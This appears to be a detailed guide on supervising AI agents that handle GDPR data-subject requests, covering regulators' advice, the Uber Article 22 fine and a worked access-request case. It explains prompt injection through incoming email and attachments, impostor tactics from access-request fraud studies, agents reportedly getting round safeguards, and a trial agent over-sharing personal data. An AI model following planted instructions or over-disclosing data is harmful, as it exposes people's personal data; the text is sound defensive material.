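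| Training | Ability to judge the decision and knowledge of the system's limits | Nobody has told the reviewer that the agent misses scanned letters |
| Independence | Freedom from pressure to agree | A bonus depends on how many requests the reviewer closes |
| Diligence | Real attention to each case, despite automation bias | The reviewer approves twenty files with one click |
| Means | Procedures and tools for stepping in at the right moment | The alert arrives after the email has gone |
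| Information | The facts of the case, the consequences, and relevant facts the agent ignored | The reviewer sees the draft but not the searches that failed |
| Time | Enough for every decision | The shop allows ten minutes for 500 documents |

The time condition is easy to check with arithmetic. A reviewer with ten minutes for 500 documents has 1.2 seconds for each. At thirty seconds each, the review takes more than four hours. If the shop can't spare that much time, it should have the reviewer check a selection, such as the documents that mention other people, and record that approval means the reviewer checked that selection.

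The information condition matters most for access requests. A reviewer who sees only the finished file can spot a document that should not be there but cannot tell whether one is missing. The approval screen should therefore also list the systems the agent searched, the searches that failed and the records it left out.

In apparent contrast, IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests because people struggle with long logs, though it would include the action's risk or a confidence score. The two agencies' advice is compatible if the screen opens with a summary and lets the reviewer see the rest. IMDA also suggests that reviewers should be able to edit an agent's plan, and that organisations can require a written reason before anyone approves or rejects a high-risk action.

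An approval should also cover only what the reviewer saw. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, which can ask for approval again when a command the user already allowed reappears with something suspicious added. The shop's approval should likewise apply to one version of a file and one address, and lapse if either changes.

To keep reviewers alert, IMDA recommends measuring how often they reject or change the agent's actions and how long they take. Few rejections may mean that people are approving without looking, or that the agent is very good. IMDA also wants reviewers to learn the common failures. In a trial by Google and Singaporean government agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance included unnecessary personal details in a significant number of cases. Its logged reasoning sometimes included the assumption that it had to pass on everything it had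 received. A reviewer of disclosure files should look for the same mistake.

The AEPD asks for regular audits of the supervision. It also warns that organisations tend to blame the supervisor when something goes wrong, even if the fault lies in the design. A person who approves sending a file to the wrong recipient has limited responsibility, and the controller is still responsible for choosing the agent and setting up the review.

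For automated processes with a great impact on people, the AEPD suggests double verification by two people, which it calls the "four eyes" principle. The earlier cost calculation shows when a second review is worth the money. If the first reviewer catches 80% of errors and the second catches 80% of the rest, the second review stops another 16% of all errors. At €20 per review and €5,000 per error, it pays for itself when the agent gets more than 2.5% of files wrong. If an error would cost €100,000, the threshold is 0.125%. These figures assume that the second reviewer judges independently. A reviewer who sees the first approval and trusts it could catch almost no further errors.

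### Stops that work without a reviewer

Reviewers see only the actions that reach a checkpoint, so the AEPD adds escalation paths, in which software monitors the agent and transfers control to a person when it detects high risk, uncertainty or an anomaly. Possible triggers include unauthorised access to personal data, repeated failed attempts to use a tool, and access to special category data that the task does not need. The last trigger avoids the problem with Barber's much broader condition on sensitive data.

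The AEPD doesn't say what should happen if nobody answers an approval request. IMDA recommends denying the action by default when supervisors are unreachable, or when the agent attempts something new for which no approval policy exists. This default is right for deleting and sending, but wrong when an agent asks on a Saturday night to close a public link to a customer list, because refusal leaves the data exposed. Teams should choose the default separately for each action, and they need a deputy for the approver.

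Circuit breakers automatically stop the agent when it shows a fault the team defined in advance, such as an endless loop or mass access to data. The shop could set its agent to stop if it opens more than 200 customers' records during one request. The exact limit matters less than having one, because handling one person's request rarely requires reading hundreds of people's records.

The AEPD also recommends a whitelist of permitted services that records each service's version and how far the organisation trusts it. The whitelist should include internal databases as well as outside services, and each activity should have access only to the part of the list it needs. IMDA also prefers limits enforced in software to instructions in a prompt, which is consistent with Uppala's results.

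The strictest limit in the guidance comes from browser security, where engineers formulated a "Rule of 2" in 2021. Meta and others later adapted it to AI agents. In the AEPD's version, an organisation should not allow an agent to combine all three of these abilities:

- processing information that the organisation does not control, such as incoming email
- accessing sensitive information
- acting automatically, with no human supervision

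An access-request agent would have all three, because it reads incoming mail, searches customers' files and sends out the result. A planted instruction could therefore make it send an attacker somebody else's file.

The shop has to remove one of the agent's three abilities. Cutting off uncontrolled information is hard, because the agent has to search support tickets that customers wrote. Cutting off personal data is impossible, because even the request contains the customer's name and address. The shop therefore has to stop the agent from acting automatically. For most privacy agents, the Rule of 2 leads to human approval in this way, for a different reason than the irreversibility test does.

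The AEPD defines "action" broadly enough to include changing the agent's long-term memory and copying sensitive information to another store inside the organisation. Nobody could approve every note an agent saves, so the shop could restrict the notes to fixed fields, such as a case number, a date and the names of the systems searched, which would leave little room for a planted instruction. The AEPD regards the rule as a minimum focused on security. An agent can satisfy it and still use inaccurate data or more data than it needs.

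### Keeping enough to reconstruct a decision

Suppose the customer complains a year later that the shop left half her data out of the file. To answer her, the shop has to reconstruct what the agent did. The AEPD spreads its advice on this over several headings, including documentation, traceability and repeatability. Applied to her request, the record would need to hold:

- the request, its purpose and legal basis, and the person who confirmed her identity
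- each source the agent searched, with the time, the query and the result
- each outside service it used, what it sent there and what came back
- the intermediate steps, including every change to the data and who or what made it
- the version and settings of the model, including the random seed, a number that fixes its chance choices
- the draft, the reviewer's decision and the file that went out

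With all of this, the shop could rerun the agent on the same values and check whether it reaches the same result, but not if the vendor has withdrawn that version of the model. The record would still show what the agent searched and what it left out, which is probably all the customer wants to know. It is harder to establish why the agent left something out. IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

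A record detailed enough for a replay contains a second copy of the customer's data, along with data about anyone else the agent read about. The AEPD recognises that logs can both protect people and harm them. Logs make it possible to audit the agent and deter abuse, but they can also be used to monitor the staff who use it, leak in a breach, or end up as training data for a model. If one agent serves several activities, its language model's logs collect information from all of them in one place.

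The AEPD proposes several ways to reduce the problem. Organisations can limit the language model's log to the origin and type of each request, and put the content in a separate log for each activity. They can also record only what they need for traceability and security, replace names with codes, and set expiry dates. They must be able to find a person's data in the logs, because the rights to access and deletion apply there too.

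Some of the conflict still remains, most obviously after a deletion. The shop wants proof that it erased the right records, but keeping their content would defeat the erasure. It could keep the record numbers, the time, the approver's name and a cryptographic fingerprint (a short code computed from the content) of each record. If an old copy turns up in a backup, the shop can use the fingerprint to check whether it matches an erased record. But the shop can't restore the record from the fingerprint for a replay, and the fingerprint may still count as personal data.

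The AEPD gives no retention periods, so each team has to choose its own. A sensible approach is to keep the full content for decisions that someone may challenge, such as refusals and disclosures, until the time for a challenge has passed. One line in the log is enough for a deadline reminder.

IMDA puts more emphasis on preserving records, and advises organisations to make sure nobody can delete the records of an agent's failures. In Europe, storing these records permanently would conflict with the GDPR's rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary. A company could instead protect them against tampering for a fixed period and then erase them.

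Another solution is to keep personal data away from the agent. IMDA describes a payroll agent at the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 that receives only reference codes for employees, while separate secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details and does the calculations. The log of the agent's steps then contains much less worth stealing. This approach can work for an agent that tracks deadlines, but an agent that has to read support tickets can't use it throughout.

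### The British and Singaporean approaches

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published its report on agentic AI in January 2026. In the main chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO agrees with the other two agencies that the organisation remains responsible for what its agent does. All three also want agents to have only the access they need. The ICO warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent might do, and rejects giving agents data just because the data might be useful later.

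The ICO gives examples of existing controls, but no list of checkpoints or detailed conditions for reviewers. One example is a spending limit above which the agent must ask for approval. Another is a requirement to ask before opening certain personal information. This is particularly relevant to privacy teams because it requires approval before the agent reads the information, while most of the Spanish and Singaporean examples concern changing or sending something.

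The ICO is also less confident about monitoring. It is unsure whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and thinks they may need other agents to do it. It notes that dividing work among specialised agents could improve accuracy but make it harder to see what data the system uses. IMDA acknowledges that agents working together create extra risks, but sees an advantage in giving each agent its own narrow permissions. A small privacy team can avoid this trade-off by using one agent with few tools.

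The ICO is the only one of the three to discuss agents in the privacy team at length. It imagines "DPO agents" that look for new or risky uses of data across an organisation and help detect breaches. The human data protection officer would decide what these agents may do and which systems they may access.

| | AEPD | ICO | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The controller sets, justifies and documents it for each activity | The organisation controls the permitted actions and data | The organisation sets it according to risk |
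| Approval | Four suggested kinds of checkpoint | Examples only | The same four kinds, plus advice on the form of requests |
| Reviewers | Detailed conditions, regular audits | Meaningful intervention, no detailed test | Training, audits, rejection rates and response times |
| Records | Enough to trace and repeat a decision, with limits on personal data | Readable, verifiable and accurate | Complete, with failures protected from deletion |
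| Legal status | Regulator's guidance on binding law | Early thinking, not guidance | Voluntary framework |

The Spanish guidance creates no new duties, but the AEPD enforces the GDPR in Spain, and the GDPR requires controllers to be able to show that they comply. A company may choose safeguards that are not in the catalogue, but if it cannot explain why it gave an agent the autonomy it did, it will be in a weak position when the AEPD investigates a complaint.

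Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, from the legal publisher Conventus Law. The framework also covers far more than personal data, including faulty payments and disrupted computer systems.

The British report has the least legal weight. The ICO states in the introduction that reports in this series "are not guidance or formal regulatory expectations". The UK's version of the GDPR still binds organisations that use agents, and the ICO's Richard Nevinson said in October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

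The UK's ICO asked companies to submit evidence on AI agents by 20 November 2026, on six themes that include security, logging and who counts as the controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which will carry more weight than a report. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on the subject as forthcoming. Until that guidance appears, a British privacy team could reasonably use the Spanish checkpoints, because the UK GDPR is based on the EU GDPR, which applies in Spain.

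## The Uber fine and the legal limit on decisions made without people

The AEPD's checkpoints are suggestions, but the GDPR limits which decisions an organisation can leave to software. In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for crossing that limit. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Uber used an AI agent; its software reacted to suspicious driving and low ratings. The case still matters for agents because, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026), the legal limit depends on a decision's consequences, not on the technology used to make it.

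### How the drivers lost their accounts

The case began in France in 2020, when a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers. There were 171 of them, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The AP took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, and it examined incidents from 2018 to 2022.

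Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. When it detected signs of fraud, it suspended the driver's account. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples: drivers who seemed to take needless detours to inflate the fare, and drivers who seemed to accept trips they did not mean to complete. Low ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed.

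The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company that makes such decisions to disclose them, give meaningful information about the logic and explain the likely consequences. The company must do this when it collects people's data, so a message telling a driver that his account is closed comes too late.

Uber disputes the decision. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. In that response, it did not deny that software imposed the suspensions. Uber also says it never automated permanent removals, which contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it said that it had discontinued these policies years ago and that drivers can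 appeal.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and leaves out the fraud suspensions. The AP has not published a total, so outsiders cannot tell how many drivers lost income.

The AP based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion for Uber, and the AP imposed a little under half of that. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR. The same French complaint had already led to two Dutch fines, €10 million in 2023 for informing drivers poorly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data to the United States.

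Uber has appealed. On 8 October 2026, the EDPB reported that no court had given a final decision, and no ruling appears to have followed. The fine may well shrink, as Sterling notes that large European fines often do after years of appeals. If the courts accept Uber's account of permanent removals, part of the case will fail, but Uber will still have to defend the temporary suspensions.

### What Article 22 covers

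According to the AP, Uber broke Article 22 of the GDPR. This article gives people a "right not to be subject" to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone using their personal data, for example to predict their reliability or their performance at work. The article applies only if three elements are present.

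The legal limit applies only if there is a decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interprets "decision" broadly enough that even a calculated credit score can qualify, as the law firm Noerr explains in *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*.

The decision must also be solely automated. Uber's suspensions met this condition because software detected the problem and closed the account before anyone looked at it. Cases are harder to judge when a person takes part but contributes little.

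Finally, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples of legal effects. The GDPR's introductory notes, called recitals, give two examples of decisions the rule is meant to cover: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment with no human involvement. The AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* describes another case, in which software uses data on a worker's productivity to set their pay for each shift. Losing access to Uber has a significant effect on drivers because they lose income.

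A suspension can be significant even if Uber later lifts it, because a driver who cannot work for a week loses a week's fares. The AEPD's checkpoint for irreversible actions would therefore miss some decisions that Article 22 covers, so a decision matrix needs a separate test for the effect on the person.

Article 22 has three exceptions. A company may make such a decision automatically if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. A company may use special category data in these decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down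 in law. According to the recitals, such decisions should not concern a child.

A right to appeal is a safeguard for decisions that already fall under an exception. It does not turn an automated decision into a human one, which weakens Uber's argument that drivers could dispute their suspensions. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should have looked at these decisions first. A privacy team therefore can't let its agent refuse requests on its own just because the refusal email invites people to reply if they disagree.

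Regulators have long treated the "right not to be subject" to these decisions as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, although the phrase might suggest otherwise. The CJEU agrees, and called the decisions "prohibited in principle" in its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The company must therefore check that the decisions are allowed before it switches the software on.

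### Token reviews and the SCHUFA ruling

Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the review is meaningful, according to guidelines that the EU's data-protection regulators adopted in 2017 and the EDPB later endorsed. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Without this requirement, a company could avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to click "approve" on every decision. The AEPD's conditions for supervision, such as enough time and freedom from pressure, describe what a meaningful review requires.

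A Dutch court applied this principle to Uber before the fine. Drivers had sued Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola Cabs over the algorithms used to manage and dismiss them. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that these reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as solely automated. This ruling is more useful to a privacy team than the fine, because few teams will let an agent refuse requests with nobody involved. They are more likely to have an overworked reviewer who approves whatever the agent proposes.

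The CJEU extended the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ went to court.

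The CJEU ruled that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision if lenders gave it a determining role. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

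SCHUFA involved two organisations, so it does not apply directly when a shop's agent recommends a refusal and the shop's own employee accepts it. The shop controls the agent and can explain what it did, so the gap in SCHUFA does not arise. But the court's reasoning makes it risky to call an agent's output "only a recommendation", because the test is how much the final decision depends on that output.

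A high acceptance rate can mean that the agent is usually right or that reviewers are missing its mistakes. Suppose the shop's staff approve 98 of the 100 refusals its agent proposes. If the two they rejected were the only mistakes, they caught every mistake. If ten of the 100 were wrong, they caught at most two, and the agent was in effect making the decisions. The shop can tell these situations apart only by having someone independently recheck a sample. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues more broadly that the law specifies too little about the quality of human oversight, and that organisations should continuously assess whether it works.

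The ruling may also affect vendors. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. A company that sells identity-check scores and decides for itself how to calculate them could be in SCHUFA's position if its clients reject everyone with a low score. A vendor that only runs the agent on the shop's behalf, as its processor, would not be in that position.

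### When an agent refuses a request

If the shop's agent refuses an access or deletion request and sends the reply without human review, the decision is clearly solely automated. It is less clear whether the effect is serious enough for Article 22 to apply, and no court appears to have ruled on this.

The best argument that Article 22 applies is that the refusal denies someone a legal right. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the GDPR both give people the right to access their own data. A refusal can also have serious practical consequences. OQ wanted to see and correct her data after being denied a loan, and someone in her position whose request is automatically refused may be denied the next loan because of the same error. If refusing credit is significant, refusing to let someone correct the data behind that decision could be too.

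The opposing argument is that a refusal doesn't change the person's rights. If the refusal is wrong, they can still enforce their right to the data through the regulator or a court. If it is correct, they never had that right. The recitals also describe the rule as covering decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, such as their health or reliability, and an agent that keeps an invoice because tax law requires it evaluates the invoice rather than the customer. Many refusals also matter little, such as one about an old list of shoes someone looked at.

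Neither side is right in every case. The point about enforcement is weak, because a driver can also go to court over a suspension, and nobody has a legal right to a loan in the way they have a right to their data. The point about personal aspects is better, but the article covers automated processing "including profiling", which implies that it also covers decisions without profiling. That point also fails when the agent refuses a request as excessive because the customer has a history of complaining, since the agent is then judging her behaviour. The argument about trivial data is convincing for the shoe list, but not for a dismissed employee who needs a personnel file, or a customer the shop has wrongly recorded as a fraudster.

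An agent cannot reliably tell serious refusals from trivial ones. People do not have to say why they want their data, so a request for old order records may come from someone who is curious or someone who needs them for a divorce. The exceptions are unlikely to permit automatic refusals. Refusing someone's request is hardly necessary for a contract with them, the GDPR's duty to answer requests does not authorise software to refuse them, and few people would consent to having software turn them down. The safest rule is for a person to approve every refusal, including partial ones. Barber's matrix leads to the same rule without the legal argument.

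The shop should also apply this rule when the agent tells the customer "we hold no data about you." If the agent searched only under her new email address, the reply has the same effect as a refusal, but she has less reason to challenge it. A person should check which searches the agent ran before that reply goes out.

By contrast, an agent that tracks deadlines decides nothing about the customer when it calculates that a reply is due on 14 March and reminds the case handler. A wrong date may make the reply late, which would breach the GDPR, but the reminder still isn't a decision about her. The table applies the same test to other tasks.

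| Task | Does Article 22 apply? | Sensible category |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a deadline | No, the agent decides nothing about the person | Autonomous |
| Taking two more months to answer | Probably not, though the delay may matter to some people | Approval, because the shop must justify it |
| Refusing access or deletion | Arguable, and likely where much depends on the data | Approval |
| Replying that there are no data | Arguable, for the same reasons | Approval |
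| Locking an account on suspicion of impersonation | Probably not for a shopper, but likely for a trader who earns a living through it | Approval |
| Scoring the risk of a new product | No, the score concerns a system | Approval above a set score, as Barber suggests |
| Sending a finished file | Probably not, since the shop is granting the request | Approval, because nobody can undo a disclosure |

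The last two rows show that Article 22 sets a minimum. An agent that sends a customer's file to an impostor seriously harms the customer, but the GDPR's rules on security and breaches deal with that more directly than Article 22 does. A team that required approval only for decisions covered by Article 22 would leave out some of the most dangerous actions.

### Reasons and complaints

The shop has to explain a refusal, whoever makes it. Under Article 12(4) of the GDPR, an organisation that does not act on a request must tell the person why, without delay and within one month. It must also tell them that they can complain to the regulator and go to court.

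The reply should therefore list the three invoices the shop has kept, cite the tax law that requires the shop to keep them and name the regulator the customer can complain to, rather than just say "We are unable to process your request". The agent can draft this letter, but the reviewer should confirm the legal ground for keeping the invoices.

If the shop lets its agent make decisions that fall under Article 22, Article 15 requires it to tell anyone who asks for their data that such decisions exist and to give them meaningful information about the logic behind them. The agent would then have to describe its own decision-making in the answers it prepares. Rijo reports that the CJEU clarified this duty in February 2025. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and if it considers them a trade secret, it must submit that claim to the regulator or a court instead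 of refusing to answer. A vendor's refusal to explain how its agent works would therefore be a poor excuse for the shop not to answer.

### The British and Californian rules

The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if, as in the EU, it has a legal or similarly significant effect. British organisations may generally make significant decisions by solely automated means if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits still apply to decisions that use special category data.

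The Act does not say exactly what makes involvement meaningful. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that organisations must consider how far a decision relied on profiling. Ministers can add detail through regulations, and the ICO had not yet published its guidance in mid-November. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for the public sector written with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent".

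A British shop could therefore let its agent refuse some simple requests without approval, even if the refusals count as significant decisions. It would still have to give a correct answer, and it would need staff to handle objections. An employer would have less freedom, because the stricter rules may apply if its agent relies on sick notes when deciding what to withhold.

New rules also require British organisations to make complaining easier, for example with an electronic form, and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, according to the National Law Review. The rules take effect on 19 June 2026, according to a guide to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* from Northern Ireland's business advice service. An agent could send the acknowledgement, but it should not judge a complaint about its own decision.

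From 1 January 2027, California's regulations on automated decision-making technology impose duties on businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The duties don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This definition of human involvement is the easiest of the three to turn into instructions for staff.

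But the Californian rules cover fewer decisions, only those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. A business that automates such a decision must notify people beforehand, explain the logic on request and usually let them opt out. Suspending a driver would probably qualify because the rules cover independent contractors. The rules do not cover refusing an access request, but wrongly refusing one or failing to honour an opt-out could still breach the state's other privacy rules.

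| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Regulators and courts require a meaningful review | The Act requires "meaningful" involvement but leaves the details open | The reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision |
| Decisions covered | Legal or similarly significant effect | Legal or similarly significant effect | Finance, housing, education, work and healthcare |
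| Starting position | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards, with strict limits for special category data | Allowed with notice and usually an opt-out |
| Agent refuses an access request alone | Arguably forbidden | Probably allowed with safeguards, unless it uses special category data | Outside these rules |

A company that operates in all three places could keep three versions of its decision matrix, but it would be simpler to require approval for refusals everywhere and use the Californian definition to train the reviewers.

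### Pending changes and the EU AI Act

The EU may relax Article 22. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would reword it to list when companies may make automated decisions. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help online lenders more than privacy teams, since refusing an access request would still not be necessary for a contract. The Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text, so the current Article 22 remains in force.

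The EU's AI Act has separate rules on human oversight, but they rarely apply to privacy agents. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's classification depends on the field it works in, not its architecture. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or serves a listed purpose in areas such as employment, credit, education and law enforcement. Answering access requests, classifying cookies and keeping the record of processing are not on the list.

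Most privacy agents therefore face only the Act's transparency rules. If an agent corresponds with a customer, for example, the customer must be able to tell that it is an AI. Nannini and colleagues add that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, so organisations have to work out the details themselves.

An agent's classification can change if its job expands. Suppose a company uses an agent to detect staff sending customer data to the wrong people. If the agent only alerts the security team to misdirected emails, it is probably outside the high-risk category. If the company also uses it to rate how carefully each employee handles data, and managers consult the ratings in appraisals, the agent is monitoring workers' performance, which the Act lists as high-risk. The company would then need to meet the Act's oversight requirements, and Article 22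 of the GDPR would also apply if the ratings largely determined who lost their job.

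## An access request handled by an agent: intake, identity and search

Ruth Calder is an invented former employee who supervised shifts in the shoe shop's British warehouse for six years, until the shop dismissed her in June. On Monday 16 November 2026, the shop's customer-service address receives a four-page email in her name from an account the shop has never seen. The writer asks for "everything you hold on me", including metadata, within fourteen days, and wants the file sent to a claims adviser. The writer also cites an American statute and a court case that does not exist, complains about an unpaid bonus, and attaches a letter of authority and a scanned driving licence.

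Calder may have written this request with a chatbot's help, or an impostor may be trying to get her personnel file. The shop's agent has to start work before anyone knows who sent the request.

### Recognising the request

British law doesn't require an access request to take a particular form. According to the ICO's detailed guidance on the right of access, people can make one in writing, verbally or on social media, to any part of an organisation and without using legal terms. An agent that monitors only the privacy team's mailbox would miss Calder's email, so customer-service staff need to know what to forward.

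At this stage the agent may read only the message. It may open a case, record the arrival date and list what the writer wants, in this case a copy of her data and an answer about her bonus. The lawyers Judge-Raza and Parsons (2026), in *AI-Generated Data Subject Access Requests*, advise organisations to handle unrelated complaints through a separate process, so her bonus question goes to the personnel department.

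The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (11 November 2026) says organisations must treat a request written with AI like any other. It warns that such requests may misstate the law, quote rules from other countries, cite non-existent cases or give false contact details. A request with these errors is still valid if it is clear that the person wants their own data.

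An agent could treat the false legal citation as a sign of spam and wrongly close the case. It could also accept the citation and set a fourteen-day deadline or reply under the American statute. Ordinary software should calculate the deadline from the dates in the case record, so nothing in the email can change it.

### Why intake is a point of attack

Strangers have a legal right to send access requests, so a company can't protect its intake system by ignoring their messages, as it can with many other systems. The ICO warns that fraudsters may use AI to create false identity documents or letters of authority. Chatbots have also made long, rambling requests common, so a strange four-page email no longer stands out. Volume is another problem. The ICO's guidance for public authorities, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), discusses bots that may be sending requests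 with no human involvement.

An agent is also exposed to prompt injection, because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its own instructions from instructions in an email. An attacker could put instructions in an attachment or in text too faint for a person to notice. Filters that look for suspicious commands are less useful here than elsewhere, because a genuine access request also consists of commands, such as "find my data", "include my emails" and "send the file to this address".

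The shop can reduce the danger by splitting the work. One model reads the email but has no access to company systems. It fills in a form with fixed fields for the name, the dates, the kinds of data and the reply address. Ordinary software rejects entries that don't fit, such as a sentence in a date field. The agent that searches the systems receives the form but not the email.

A hidden instruction could still distort the form, for instance by entering another employee's name, so the person who confirms the requester's identity should compare the form with the original email. The searching agent will also meet text from outsiders in the mailboxes it reads, and should therefore have no tool for sending anything. As Uppala's tests showed, telling it not to send would be weaker protection. In October the ICO contacted several AI developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards, according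 to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

### How impostors have used access requests

Identity fraud through access requests predates AI agents. In *GDPArrrrr*, Pavur and Knerr (2019) tested how easily someone could use the GDPR to obtain another person's data. Knerr agreed to be the victim, and Pavur used a new Gmail account in Knerr's name to send requests to about 150 organisations in two waves. The first wave relied on facts a stranger could find or guess, such as Knerr's phone number and email addresses. The second also used information obtained in the first.

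Pavur made the request broad to keep recipients busy while the one-month deadline ran. He asked about past data leaks, which hinted at a lawsuit, and offered to prove identity only through a secure online portal, which many smaller firms do not have.

Slightly more than half of the organisations held data about Knerr. About a quarter of those, roughly twenty, sent sensitive data without checking who was asking. Another 15% asked for proof that an impostor could easily steal or forge, such as a signed statement. About 40% asked for proof that this impostor could not provide, usually a login or an email from the registered address. A further 3% mistook the request for a deletion request and deleted the account. The data Pavur received included Knerr's US Social Security number, ten digits of a payment card number, and leaked passwords that still worked on at least ten accounts, one of them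 at a bank.

Some organisations set a sound rule but then waived it. A gaming company asked for a login but sent the data anyway after Pavur claimed to have forgotten the password. A rail operator asked for a copy of a passport but accepted a postmarked envelope instead.

The percentages are rough, because the experiment had one victim and an informal sample that leaned towards British and American organisations. They may also understate the risk, since Pavur forged no identity documents. Later studies found similar weaknesses. In *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020), Bufalieri and colleagues ran a larger test on 326 organisations and found flaws at more than 32% of them. A review of research on data rights, *SoK* (2023), gives success rates of roughly 30% to 70% for impostors who used an email address resembling the victim's.

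*Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR 'Right Of Access' Policies* (Di Martino, Meers and colleagues, 2022) reports the most discouraging result. In 2019 some of the same researchers had tricked 15 organisations into disclosing data, then told them how to fix the problem. Two years later the team retested 40 organisations from that study, using registered letters with a doctored copy of an identity card and a story about emails bouncing from the victim's real address. Seventeen disclosed data to the false address, including eight of the 15 that had been told how to fix the problem two years earlier. The rise from 15 to 17 does not prove that checks had got worse, because the second attack was different and perhaps more persuasive.

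These studies tested organisations' ordinary procedures and did not set out to test AI agents. An agent might do better than a tired clerk, because software can apply the same rule to every excuse. But if the model can waive the rule, an excuse that works once may work at every company that uses the same product.

### Checking Calder's identity and her adviser's authority

The scanned driving licence proves very little. Di Martino and colleagues report that many organisations accept a copy of an identity card with everything blacked out except the name, date of birth and photograph. An impostor can find all three on social media and edit them into an image of another card, and organisations generally lack the tools to detect the change. The shop also has no record of Calder's licence number, so it has nothing to compare the scan with.

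A better test is whether the writer controls something the shop already has on file. Software can text a code to the mobile number in Calder's personnel record and report to the agent only whether the writer returned it correctly, so the agent never has to open the record. If staff check by phone, they should call her rather than rely on an incoming call, because a caller can fake the number that appears on the screen.

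This test can also fail, because a former partner may still be able to answer the victim's phone. Di Martino and colleagues mention a case in which the impostor and the victim were divorcing. If Calder has changed her number, staff can write to her home address or ask about something only she and the shop are likely to know, such as the net pay on her last payslip. A bank account number is a poor choice, because a victim may not be able to change it after a leak.

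The letter of authority needs a separate check. The ICO recommends that organisations contact the person concerned directly if they suspect AI produced such a letter. A personnel officer phones Calder on the number on file. She says that she wrote the email with a chatbot and did hire the adviser, but the chatbot made up the adviser's street address. If the agent had sent the file there, a stranger might now have her disciplinary record.

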